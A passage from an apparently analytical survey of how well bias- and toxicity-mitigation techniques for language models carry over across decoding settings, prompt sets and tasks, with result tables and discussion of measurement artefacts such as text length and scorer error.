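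Results from LLaMA 7B, a 2023 base model from Meta, fit this explanation fairly well. Esiobu and colleagues ran it at temperature 0.7 with k at 40 (the "narrow" setting) and at temperature 1.0 with p at 0.9 (the "broad" setting). The table gives the share of texts that were toxic or, for the last two prompt sets, negative in regard, and the share of groups that the researchers flagged. They flagged a group if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of toxic or negative texts was above the overall rate for that prompt set.

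| Prompt set | Negative texts: narrow | Broad | Groups flagged: narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.23% | 0.31% | 60% | 64% |
| ToxiGen | 15.0% | 14.7% | 64% | 50% |
| AdvPromptSet | 23.3% | 22.3% | 71% | 58% |
| Regard templates | 18.3% | 24.9% | 67% | 50% |
| HolisticBiasR | 17.7% | 23.4% | 67% | 77% |

The broad setting made texts more negative on BOLD, the Regard templates and HolisticBiasR, which puts hundreds of other identity terms into the Regard templates. It also raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.79% to 1.74%. Toxicity fell slightly on AdvPromptSet, a collection of online comments chosen to provoke toxic replies, as one would expect if those prompts already make hostile words likely. It also fell slightly on ToxiGen, but that set has only 431 prompts, so the fall could be noise.

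The share of flagged groups follows no such pattern. It fell on the Regard templates and rose on HolisticBiasR, although both use the same sentence frames and scorer. Most of these changes involve very few groups. Regard went from four of six groups flagged to three, and BOLD from 15 of 25 to 16. HolisticBiasR covers more than 700 groups, so its rise of 10 points, or roughly 80 groups, is harder to dismiss. Part of that rise could come from the method, because confidence intervals widen as negative texts become more common, and a wider interval makes a group easier to flag. But by a rough calculation, this accounts for less than 2 of the 10 points.

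Temperature and truncation changed together in this comparison, so it can't show which mattered. Esiobu and colleagues didn't test any mitigation on LLaMA. They tested mitigations on GPT-2 with the narrow setting and on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, with the broad one. Where a technique worked better on one of those two models, the difference in decoding could be part of the reason.

Comparing two sampling methods at one setting each is also risky, because a small change in a setting can change which one looks safer. At temperature 0.9, GPT-2 Large was more toxic under top-k sampling with k at 70 than under top-p sampling with p at 0.6, but less toxic when k was 50. With a beam wider than 20, Das and Balke found that beam search made GPT-2 more toxic than any top-k or top-p setting they tried. They suggest that searching for the single most probable text can produce a stereotype that the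 model has learned thoroughly. Work by Sheng's group had favoured beam search, but Das and Balke measured how toxic the texts were, not the gap between Black and white people, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

Some researchers treat decoding settings as a way to reduce bias. Das and Balke looked for settings that balanced low toxicity and negativity against human ratings of quality, and recommended a p of 0.6 to 0.7, or a temperature of about 0.7 combined with top-p. Esiobu and colleagues list both of the 2022 experiments among methods for reducing bias. Because this kind of mitigation consists of the sampling settings, a user who changes them removes it.

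### BiasFilter with three ways of sampling

BiasFilter generates several candidate texts and keeps the fairest. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it works under different decoding methods by running it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with greedy decoding, temperature sampling and top-p sampling, using prompts that ask the model to continue a text. GPT-4 rated the stereotyping in each output from 0 to 99. They report notable reductions in stereotyping with all three methods, with slight differences between age, gender, race and religion, and conclude that BiasFilter is "robust to different decoding strategies".

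The BiasFilter comparison includes the untreated model only under greedy decoding, so it supports a weaker conclusion about sampling. For temperature and top-p sampling, the difference from that baseline combines the effect of BiasFilter with the effect of switching from greedy decoding to sampling. Suppose the untreated model scores 16 under greedy decoding and 13 under temperature sampling, and BiasFilter with temperature sampling scores 10. The comparison would show an effect of 6 points when the real effect is 3. If sampling makes the untreated model worse instead, the comparison understates the benefit.

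Only the greedy comparison uses matching settings, and its result is puzzling. Strictly greedy decoding produces identical candidates, so BiasFilter should have returned the untreated model's text. If the improvement is real, the candidates must still have differed, perhaps because each started with a different likely token and continued greedily from there. In that case, the result doesn't show that BiasFilter would work without variety among its candidates.

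A separate test suggests that variety does matter. Stereotyping scores generally fell when Cheng and colleagues raised the number of new continuations for each kept text from 4 to 20, though they differed only slightly between 3 and 7 continuations.

The decoding test also used text continuation, the task on which BiasFilter does best with this model. In the main results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which used top-k sampling, the average score over the four attributes fell by 37% on this task, from 16.5 to 10.5. In conversations it fell by only 14%, from 17.1 to 14.7, and the score for age barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.1. Because the effect is smaller in conversations, it might be more sensitive to sampling there, but the decoding test didn't include them. The scores also measure how much stereotyping the texts contain, so they don't show whether the gap between groups narrowed.

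### FairToT at three temperatures

The second test of a mitigated system involves a model that judges toxicity rather than writing open-ended text. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairToT, a method for online moderation, where a model may rate the same hostile sentence differently depending on which group it mentions. FairToT first replaces the group named in a sentence with a placeholder, as in "<group> should not be allowed to live here", and inserts several groups in turn. The model then estimates the probability that each version is implicit hate speech, meaning hostility expressed indirectly.

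FairToT then calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.5 · (variance across groups for this sentence, scaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.5 · (average variance for each group across sentences)

If the risk reaches 0.35, a second prompt tells the model to judge the sentence while ignoring the group and to keep all its probabilities within 0.02 of each other.

Ren and colleagues ran the treated system at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 on three collections of hateful or offensive text. Their measure of unfairness within a sentence is the average variance of the model's ratings across groups. Its square root gives a more readable figure, the typical spread in percentage points:

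| Model and text collection | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Latent Hatred | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, Offensive Slang | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ToxiGen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Latent Hatred | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Offensive Slang | 0.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxiGen | 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Temperature makes almost no difference for GPT-3.5, but the spread in Llama's ratings on two of the three collections is about ten times as large at a temperature of 0.5 as at 0. The treated Llama's ratings are still more even than the untreated ratings in the main tests, which differ by at least 10 points on Offensive Slang and 18 on ToxiGen. This suggests that FairToT still helps at higher temperatures, but calculating how much would require an untreated run at each temperature.

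The second prompt includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the ratings in a repeating pattern, so that they aren't exactly equal. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, and its square root is 0.8 percentage points. A spread of 0.8 therefore means that the model followed the instruction almost perfectly. It doesn't show that the model would rate the groups alike without being told to return matching numbers.

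Llama's larger spread probably comes from a few sentences where it failed to follow the instruction. On Offensive Slang at temperature 0.5, the variance averages 0.0065 but has a standard deviation of 0.032, about five times the average. This would happen if Llama followed the instruction on 96% of sentences and gave ratings with a spread of about 40 points on the other 4%. Such rare failures would also explain why 0.5 looks worse than 1.0, since a handful of sentences could determine the order. For a moderation service, gross inconsistency on 4% of sentences is a different problem from slight inconsistency on every sentence, but both can produce the same average variance.

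Ren and colleagues conclude that a temperature of 0 gives the most reliable results. Their second measure doesn't support this, because it is lowest at temperature 0 in only one of the six cases. It is also a poor measure of inequality. It reflects how far the rating for each group departs from the rating for the sentence with no group, and how much that departure varies from sentence to sentence, so it could be large even if every group received identical ratings.

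BiasFilter and FairToT do not change the model's next-token probabilities. There is a more direct mathematical reason to expect temperature to affect techniques that rescale those probabilities, such as self-debiasing and DExperts, but the tests of BiasFilter and FairToT do not cover them.

### Temperature in newer models' decisions

Two recent experiments varied the temperature of newer models without adding a mitigation. Both measured the models' decisions, which looked somewhat fairer at higher temperatures.

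Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAMER*, had language models play characters in video games. The models offered discounts to customers, divided resources among teammates, or chose whether to cooperate with a rival, raid it or stay neutral. The prompts varied the characters' race, age, nationality or occupation. Shi and colleagues averaged ten decisions for each pair of characters and scored how similar the averages were:

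fairness = 1 / (1 + log(1 + spread of the decisions / size of the average decision))

A score of 1 means the model treats every pair alike. For DeepSeek-V3.2, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved the score by at most about 5%. The choice between cooperating, raiding and staying neutral was the most sensitive to temperature. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect, changing the score by up to 10%. This agrees with the 2026 audit of Qwen2.5, where the type of document mattered more than decoding on average.

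An increase of 5% is small, but so is the mitigation's benefit in the same paper. An instruction to ignore race, age and similar traits raised DeepSeek's average score from 77.9 to 83.6 on a 100-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 85.9 to 88.0. Shi and colleagues tested the instruction only at a temperature of 1.0. If they had compared an untreated model at 0 with a treated one at 1.0, temperature could have accounted for a good part of the apparent improvement in some tasks.

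A higher temperature can raise this score because the model no longer acts on a slight preference every time. Suppose a model leans slightly towards raiding elves and slightly towards staying neutral with dwarves. At temperature 0 it always raids the elves and never the dwarves. At temperature 1 it might raid elves 70% of the time and dwarves 30%. In the formula above, with natural logarithms, the fairness score for these two groups rises from 0.59 to 0.75. The model's preferences haven't changed, but it does treat the two groups more equally on average.

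Randomness can also hide a bias without reducing it, as the other experiment illustrates. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked for a prison sentence. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, and used a regression to estimate each detail's effect on the sentence. Across 12 models, fewer details had a statistically significant effect at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, and the sentences were less consistent. Most models still showed significant bias overall at temperature 1.

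Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness may mask the bias, and the arithmetic of significance tests supports this. A test divides the estimated effect by its standard error, and a result above about 2 counts as significant. Suppose the model gives women sentences 4% shorter than men for the same crime, with a standard error of 1.6%. The result is 2.5, which is significant. If a higher temperature doubles the standard error to 3.2%, the result falls to 1.25 and the bias is no longer counted, although the 4% difference remains. A mitigation that only made the model's sentences more erratic would reduce the count in the same way. The estimated difference in sentence length, with its margin of error, would show whether the bias had changed.

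## Does a mitigation still work on different prompts and tasks?

A mitigation that narrows a gap on one set of prompts can widen it on another. UDDIA removed most of GPT-2's toxicity gap between men and women on short templates, but nearly tripled it on sentences adapted from Wikipedia. Other techniques held up better on the same prompts, and simple instructions have mostly kept working across two tasks in newer models. But much of the newer evidence measures how biased a model's texts are overall, rather than how differently the model treats two groups.

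### Templates and Wikipedia sentences

Yang and colleagues tested four techniques on the smallest GPT-2 with two prompt sets, keeping the decoding settings and the 30-token limit the same. The simple set puts each group into ten Regard templates, as in "The woman had a job as", which makes 20 prompts for gender and 30 for race. The diverse set has 1,000 prompts for gender and 1,500 for race. It takes sentence openings from BOLD and replaces each person's name with an explicit label, as in "The woman is an American film writer". Perspective scored only the continuations, so the prompts' wording could not directly affect the toxicity scores, unlike in the 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues.

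The table gives the difference between groups in average toxicity score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The race comparison covers Black, white and Asian people.

| | Gender, simple | Gender, diverse | Race, simple | Race, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 1.62 | 0.42 | 13.67 | 9.90 |
| Trigger | 1.61 | 0.27 | 4.31 | 2.85 |
| Self-debiasing | 1.66 | 0.68 | 8.96 | 4.86 |
| A-INLP | 0.79 | 0.04 | 1.83 | 2.29 |
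| UDDIA | 0.63 | 1.16 | 2.70 | 6.52 |

For gender, UDDIA cuts the gap from 1.62 to 0.63 on the simple prompts but raises it from 0.42 to 1.16 on the diverse ones. Judging by the published spread between five runs, these changes are about three and six standard errors, so neither looks like sampling noise. Still, all the gender gaps are small, and the widened gap on diverse prompts is smaller than the untreated gap on simple ones.

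The race gaps are much larger, so they are more relevant to practical use. UDDIA removes 80% of the gap on simple template prompts but only 34% on diverse prompts from Wikipedia, which moves it from second place to last. Triggers remove 68% on the simple prompts and 71% on the diverse ones, A-INLP goes from 87% to 77%, and self-debiasing improves from 34% to 51%. A developer who chose UDDIA over triggers because of its results on templates would end up with more than twice the gap on Wikipedia sentences (6.52 against 2.85).

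Yang and colleagues' main results average the two prompt sets. On that average, UDDIA lowers the gender gap in toxicity from 1.02 to 0.89. This small drop combines a large benefit on one prompt set with a large harm on the other.

They attribute UDDIA's weaker results to the simple way it estimates which group a word belongs to. For gender, it can use pairs like "she" and "he". For race, it relies largely on first names and surnames such as Lakisha, Ellen and Choi, which give a weaker signal. Longer prompts also make the task harder.

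Overcorrection could also explain the worse results on gender. UDDIA continued "The man worked as" with "a waitress at a bar", which suggests that it sometimes pushes text past neutral into the other group's stereotype. A shift that corrects a large gap can reverse a small one. For example, a shift of 1.58 points would turn a gap of 0.42 against one sex into a gap of 1.16 against the other. The published gaps are absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

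Two of the techniques that held up better come with reservations. Yang and colleagues searched for new triggers for each prompt set, so their results don't show that a single trigger works on both. They are also inconsistent about robustness. In the main text they call the triggers "not robust with different prompts", but in the appendix they report no significant difference between the triggers they tried on each set.

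A-INLP achieved its small gender gap partly by producing poor text. For example, it continued "The woman was regarded as" with "highly experienced highly skilled experienced highly experienced". Human raters gave its texts 2.03 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.03 for untreated GPT-2 and 3.82 for UDDIA. Repeated compliments are harmless whichever group they describe, so the gap of 0.04 may be weak evidence of fairness. The published samples about race are more readable, so repetition is a weaker explanation for A-INLP's results on race.

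Whether a technique carries over to other prompts also depends on the measure of bias. For race, A-INLP narrowed the sentiment gap from 10.24 to 8.78 on simple prompts but widened it from 5.70 to 6.74 on diverse ones. Self-debiasing widened the sentiment gap from 10.24 to 17.31 on simple prompts and narrowed it from 5.70 to 4.50 on diverse ones. Yet it narrowed the toxicity gap on both kinds of prompt.

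### Web text and dialect

On the 175 pairs of web-text prompts, A-INLP went from best to worst. The toxicity gap was 20.6 points for untreated GPT-2 Large, 24.6 with a trigger, 29.7 with self-debiasing, 30.9 with the version of UDDIA that targets only bias, and 35.4 with A-INLP. A-INLP raised perplexity from 25 to 87, which led Yang and colleagues to suspect that its projections failed to generalise to these prompts. They also used a larger model, a higher temperature and a shorter length limit for this test, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

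A second test on race shows a more basic problem with these figures. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large on 2,019 pairs of prompts, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. The untreated model produced at least one toxic text for 73.5% of the standard prompts and 83.9% of the African American ones. The difference is 10.4 points, yet the reported gap is 23.3. The larger figure is probably the share of pairs in which only one prompt, of either dialect, led to toxic text.

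If the web-text figures count the same thing, chance affects them strongly. If both prompts in a pair have the same probability p of leading to toxic text, independently of each other, their results will differ in a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is highest when p is 0.5. The untreated model produced toxic text for 71% of the web-text prompts, and the four techniques that target only bias reduced this to between 36% and 60%. All four rates are closer to 50%, so results would differ in more pairs even if the model treated men and women identically.

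The results for the other techniques fit this explanation. Only two treated models did not widen the reported gap, and they also had the lowest toxicity, at 20% and 10% of prompts. The wider gaps in the other seven are therefore only weak evidence that those techniques made the model less fair.

The dialect test does allow a proper comparison, because Yang and colleagues publish the toxicity rate for each group:

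| | Standard American English | African American English | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 73.5% | 83.9% | 10.4 points | 1.1 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 40.8% | 48.9% | 8.1 points | 1.2 |
| DExperts | 18.2% | 29.8% | 11.6 points | 1.6 |
| UDDIA against toxicity and bias | 10.2% | 23.9% | 13.7 points | 2.3 |

The combined version of UDDIA makes the model much less toxic for both groups, but speakers of Standard American English benefit more. It leaves the largest gap of the four by either measure. Its signals for race are mostly names and places, and a prompt in African American English may not contain any. Part of the difference may also come from Perspective, which tends to give texts in that dialect higher toxicity scores.

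### Six prompt sets and two models

Esiobu and colleagues used six prompt sets to test three techniques: self-debiasing, triggers, and an instruction to avoid bias and toxicity. They refined the instruction over ten rounds by having a language model suggest revisions and keeping those that led to the least biased or toxic text. They tested all three techniques on GPT-2 XL, but left out triggers on the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 because searching for them on such a large model would have taken too much compute.

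The table shows how much each technique changed the share of toxic texts or, for the last two prompt sets, the share of texts with negative regard. These are changes in overall levels, not in gaps between groups.

| Prompt set | GPT-2 XL: instruction | GPT-2 XL: self-debiasing | GPT-2 XL: trigger | BlenderBot 3: instruction | BlenderBot 3: self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | +30% | −64% | −8% | −24% | +29% |
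| BOLD | +83% | −71% | +31% | −30% | +181% |
| ToxiGen | +3% | −47% | +45% | −8% | −7% |
| AdvPromptSet | +3% | −41% | −4% | −27% | −10% |
| Regard templates | −19% | −26% | −27% | −42% | −4% |
| HolisticBiasR | −1% | −25% | +9% | −34% | +11% |

Two combinations of mitigation and model helped on every prompt set. Self-debiasing lowered the rates in GPT-2 XL by 46% on average, and the instruction lowered them in BlenderBot 3 by 28%. The other three combinations helped on some prompt sets and did harm on others.

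The most informative comparison is between the Regard templates and HolisticBiasR, which differ only in that HolisticBiasR names hundreds of other groups. For GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing worked equally well on both. The trigger cut negative regard by 27% for the original six groups but raised it by 9% for the wider set, an increase that testing on only the original groups would have missed. The instruction's 19% benefit almost disappeared on the wider set.

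Comparisons between other pairs of prompt sets are less clear. Esiobu and colleagues generated up to 100 tokens for BOLD, ToxiGen and AdvPromptSet but up to 30 for the rest, and they used three different classifiers. A technique's effect could therefore appear to depend on the prompts when it depends on output length or the classifier.

The largest change in the table is BlenderBot 3's 181% rise on BOLD, from 0.57% to 1.60%. Esiobu and colleagues warn that toxicity on BOLD is so rare that changes may be noise, and they used only a tenth of the prompts for some of the self-debiasing tests on this model. But even a tenth of BOLD is about 2,370 prompts. With one text per prompt, 1.60% would be 38 toxic texts, compared with 13 or 14 at the untreated rate. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

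It is unclear why self-debiasing worked so much better on GPT-2 XL than on BlenderBot 3. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that a very large model is harder to steer by reweighting single tokens and better at following instructions. The models' different decoding settings could also explain part of the difference, because BlenderBot 3's settings let through more of the rare tokens that self-debiasing barely penalises. Separating the two explanations would require running both models with both settings.

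Esiobu and colleagues also compared groups by counting those whose rate of toxic or negative texts might exceed the overall rate. By this measure, self-debiasing helped GPT-2 XL much less. The number of flagged groups fell from 18 to 11 of 25 on BOLD, but only from 10 to 9 of 14 on ToxiGen and from 18 to 17 of 24 on AdvPromptSet. On the Regard templates it stayed at four of six. Self-debiasing made texts about most groups less toxic but did little to change which groups had worse results than others.

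The trigger produced the opposite result on ToxiGen. Toxicity rose by 45%, yet the number of flagged groups fell from 10 to 8. For the group with the highest rate, the 95% confidence interval moved up from 17–24% to 22–30%. The count improved because fewer groups stood out above the higher overall rate.

In BlenderBot 3, self-debiasing raised the share of flagged groups on four of the five prompt sets that name groups, including from 79% to 95% on HolisticBiasR. This may largely be an artefact of sample size. Wider confidence intervals make groups easier to flag, and using a tenth of the prompts makes the intervals about three times as wide, so Esiobu and colleagues could have flagged more groups wherever they used the smaller sample, even if the model had not changed.

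Human ratings cast doubt on one of the strongest results, that self-debiasing roughly halved GPT-2 XL's toxicity on ToxiGen prompts. That result came from an automatic classifier, whose toxicity scores fell from 11.9% to 6.3%. Crowdworkers read at least 500 texts from each version, enough to notice a fall by half, but found rude, disrespectful or offensive language in 20% before and 19% after. On the Regard templates, self-debiasing helped according to both the classifier and the crowdworkers, whose ratings of negative regard fell from 22% to 13%. The benefit therefore seems to carry over to ToxiGen only when toxicity is scored automatically.

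### Familiar and unfamiliar story prompts

A mitigation trained on one kind of text may fail when users ask for another. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* tests this on stories. It treats prompts from a creative-writing collection as familiar and 300 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts as unfamiliar. Three classifiers score each text for stereotypes or sensitive content, and a higher average is worse. These scores, too, measure overall bias rather than a gap between groups.

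| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.395 | 0.454 |
| The same model, debiased in advance | 0.389 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.289 | 0.452 |
| The same model, with self-correction | 0.395 | 0.437 |

The debiased DeepSeek model is slightly better than the original on familiar prompts and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. The differences are tiny, although the pattern is what one would expect if debiasing failed to generalise. On the toxic prompts, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so with 300 prompts the difference of 0.017 is only a little more than one standard error. The benefit on familiar prompts is even smaller, at 0.006. Because debiasing had no clear effect on familiar prompts, this comparison can't show whether its effects carry over to unfamiliar ones.

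Self-correction has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. It raises Qwen3-4B's score, where higher is worse, by 0.106 on familiar prompts (ordinary requests for stories) and lowers it by 0.015 on unfamiliar ones (toxic prompts). A developer who tested it only on toxic prompts would see the small benefit and miss the larger harm.

The table can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of toxic subject matter. The unfamiliar prompts are fragments of web sentences that the researchers chose for their toxicity, while the familiar ones ask for a story. A detector could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, but such different formats would make that easy. The researchers also did not show that the debiased DeepSeek model had trained on anything like the familiar prompts.

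Their own technique, CAP-TTA, tries to avoid the problem by adjusting the model while it writes. The model produces a story in four segments of 128 tokens. After each segment, three toxicity classifiers score it, and if their average exceeds 0.3, the method updates a small set of added weights using a few safe texts. The update is

new weights = old weights − α · P · g

where g is the gradient that would make the safe texts more likely, α is the step size, and P scales each weight's step. The researchers calculate P in advance from safe text. It gives small steps to weights whose gradients are usually large, which keeps the updates stable when there are only a few examples to learn from. The added weights return to their starting values before the next prompt.

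In principle, this method could help with prompts that no developer anticipated, because it responds to what the model has written. But it can respond only to what its classifiers detect. In a published example, "Asian students are good at math" scored 0.33, just above the threshold, and one classifier gave it almost zero.

The measured benefit is small. On the toxic prompts, CAP-TTA lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 0.452 to 0.443, or to 0.437 with different parameters, a drop of at most about one standard error. Updating after every segment gave 0.456, slightly worse than no mitigation. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.25 gave 0.469, and lowering it to 0.2 gave 0.456. Small changes to the threshold can move the score by more than the apparent benefit, and in no consistent direction, so the benefit may well be noise. Human annotators judged 2 of 20 texts biased with CAP-TTA and 3 of 20 without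 it.

CAP-TTA scored 0.487 with 64-token segments and 0.433 with 256-token segments. The researchers ran the untreated model only with 128-token segments, so CAP-TTA's effect at the other lengths is unknown.

### From multiple choice to conversation

A test that only compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences, like the one by Chand and colleagues, may reveal little about bias in generated text. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a trigger raised GPT-2's score for treating StereoSet's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally from 82 to 91, where 100 means no preference. In text generated from the simple gender prompts, the same technique barely changed the toxicity gap, which was 1.62 without it and 1.61 with it.

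Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared eight techniques by their effect on models' responses. Four techniques use prompts:

- Self-awareness adds a warning about a type of bias to the question.
- Self-reflection asks the model to check its answer for bias and answer again.
- Self-help has the model rewrite the question before answering it.
- Chain-of-thought asks it to reason step by step while avoiding bias.

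The other four methods change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train the model on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped continuations. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two tasks are quite different. One uses BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, such as who is more productive, a person who jogs or a person who uses a wheelchair. The other, FairMT-Bench, consists of five-turn conversations, of which Xu and colleagues score the last reply. The measure in both is the share of responses free of bias. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

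| Technique | BBQ | Change | Conversations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | | 76.8% | |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% | +0.1 | 89.2% | +12.4 |
| Self-reflection | 82.7% | +30.3 | 83.0% | +6.1 |
| Self-help | 95.5% | +43.1 | 78.8% | +2.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 82.8% | +30.4 | 94.4% | +17.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | −0.3 | 82.1% | +5.3 |
| DPO | 58.6% | +6.2 | 82.5% | +5.7 |
| Task vector | 82.8% | +30.4 | 80.6% | +3.8 |
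| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | −6.3 | 88.7% | +11.9 |

A mitigation's ranking on BBQ does not predict its ranking in conversations. Self-help is the best of the eight mitigations on BBQ but the worst in conversations. Self-awareness does almost nothing on BBQ but ranks second in conversations. Only chain-of-thought ranks near the top on both.

The direction of the effect is more stable, at least for prompts. Of the 28 combinations of four prompting techniques and seven models, 27 improved results on both tasks. Of the 22 combinations of training technique and model, nine improved both tasks, four worsened both, and nine improved one but worsened the other, although a few of those declines were under one percentage point. Prompting worked better here than in LTF-TEST, where short fairness instructions increased the degree of bias in essays. But LTF-TEST measures favouritism between groups, while Xu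 and colleagues measure overall bias.

Some differences between tasks have plausible causes. A short BBQ question is easier to rewrite neutrally than a long conversation. Xu and colleagues found that after self-help, 3.8% of responses no longer matched the original question. They also suggest that Safe RLHF's reward for helpfulness makes models more decisive. Decisiveness is a disadvantage on BBQ questions with no right answer, where the model should decline to choose.

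The BBQ score is also easy to misread. The prompt asks the model to choose between two people, and both an anti-stereotyped choice and a refusal to choose count as unbiased. A model that always chose at random would therefore score only 50%, despite having no preference for the stereotype. Llama's 52.4% may mean that it nearly always picks someone, with little preference either way. If so, a rise to 95.5% means that it now refuses far more often or favours the anti-stereotyped answer.

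Xu and colleagues found that self-reflection raised the BBQ score in all seven models they tested, while Feng and colleagues found that a similar review lowered BBQ accuracy in all four of theirs. This apparent conflict may arise because Xu and colleagues used only questions without enough information to answer. Reviewing an answer could lead a model to change it to "unknown", which is right for those questions but wrong when the text contains the answer.

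The scoring of conversations could miss a polite stereotype. A reply counts as biased only if at least two of three automatic judges reject it, and two of the judges check mainly for unsafe or toxic content. In a human check, the combined verdict matched people's judgments on 94% of replies.

A mitigation can also improve a model's bias score while damaging its other abilities. The task-vector method raised Llama's BBQ score by 30 points, but the model's accuracy on COPA fell from 94% to 60%. COPA tests cause and effect with two options per question, so guessing would give 50%. A model that has lost much of its ability to reason may avoid stereotyped answers for reasons unrelated to fairness.

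### From one type of bias to another

Xu and colleagues also trained models on one type of bias at a time and tested them on all nine types in BBQ. DPO on gender examples alone did about as well as DPO on every type in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning generalised best when the data covered all types. Most of the gains were in Llama 3.1. Nearly all the trained versions of Qwen2.5 scored lower than the original.

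They suggest that the gender examples may be of higher quality or may implicitly cover other biases, such as those about social class. But DPO could also have trained the model to choose the less expected answer in general. Because anti-stereotyped answers count as unbiased, this would raise the score for every group, including groups absent from the training data. It would also create a new gap in the opposite direction, which this score can't detect.

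## When is a change across settings a real failure, and when is it an artefact of measurement?

A mitigation's measured effect can shrink from one setting to another even when the technique changes the model in the same way in both. The difference can come from text length, the summary statistic, scorer errors, the handling of refusals, or chance. A technique really fails when, in the new setting, the mitigated model treats the groups no more equally than the original model does.

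### How length alone moves the score

A variation on the earlier per-token example shows how length distorts a technique's measured effect. Suppose that every token has a 0.02 probability of being toxic in texts about group A and 0.01 in texts about group B, whatever came before. A mitigation lowers A's probability to 0.015 and leaves B's alone, so it removes half of the per-token gap at every position. With a per-token probability q, the chance that a text of n tokens contains at least one toxic token is

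P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Length | A, untreated | A, mitigated | B | Ratio, untreated | Gap, untreated | Gap, mitigated | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 18.3% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 1.91 | 8.7 points | 4.5 points | 49% |
| 100 tokens | 86.7% | 77.9% | 63.4% | 1.37 | 23.3 points | 14.5 points | 38% |
| 300 tokens | 99.8% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 1.05 | 4.7 points | 3.8 points | 18% |

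The mitigated model is the same at every text length, but the technique appears in the last column to lose most of its effect in long texts. At 300 tokens, nearly every text about either group contains a toxic token, so this measure leaves almost no room for a gap or an improvement. In percentage points, the effect rises from 4.3 to 8.8 and then falls to 0.8.

Converting each rate P to −ln(1 − P) removes this distortion because the converted value grows in proportion to length. Dividing A's value by B's therefore gives the same ratio at every length, 2.01 without the mitigation and 1.50 with it. If rates measured at two lengths agree after this conversion, length alone can explain the apparent change. The conversion assumes that toxic tokens occur independently, but in real text an early word can affect later ones.

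To test whether a mitigation fades over a long text, a researcher can score equal-sized windows of the same texts, such as tokens 1 to 20 and tokens 181 to 200. If the mitigation narrows the gap between groups in the early window but not in the late one, it has faded. In ordinary sampling, the length limit doesn't affect the next-token probabilities, so the first 20 tokens of a 200-token continuation behave like a 20-token continuation. The comparison doesn't work for beam search or for prompts that request a particular length, and it leaves out texts that end early.

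Shorter texts can also make a technique look effective when it isn't. If a technique shortened texts from 20 tokens to 15 but left both per-token probabilities at 0.02 and 0.01, the gap would fall from 15.0 to 12.1 points, an apparent reduction of 19%.

### Scorers behave differently on short and long text

A longer text is more likely to contain a toxic token, but it does not necessarily get a higher toxicity score, because classifiers rate the text as a whole. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) sent 20 requests for insults to GPT-4 and specified different lengths. Average toxicity was 0.478 for answers of about 20 words, 0.463 for 74 words and 0.382 for 528 words. To check whether Perspective gives texts lower scores just because they are long, they repeated each short answer 25 times. The repeated texts scored slightly higher than the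 originals.

The repeated-insult check has two weaknesses. If Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, it scored about four repetitions of a short insult and roughly the first sixth of a 528-word answer. The lower score may then mean only that long answers begin more mildly. The check also doesn't test how polite sentences around an insult affect the score.

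Averages by length can mislead too. *TrustGPT* (2023) reports that toxicity rose up to a text length of around 10 and then declined. Short and long answers may differ in content, so this doesn't show that raising the length limit makes a model less toxic.

The unit of text being scored also matters. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found that Perspective's score for a whole document differed from the average of its scores for the document's parts. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. According to *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models identify harmful sentences less precisely in longer texts that mix harmful and harmless content.

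Very short texts are also hard to score, because partial sentences are often unlike the text that scorers were trained on. Akyürek and colleagues therefore included the prompts in what they scored. Longer continuations give the model more opportunity to change the subject. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued "the ladies should know how to" with a remark that some man is a fool. The text scored 0.88 for toxicity and was counted as toxic towards women.

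### What scorer error does to a gap

Let p be the true share of toxic texts, s the share of toxic texts that the scorer flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

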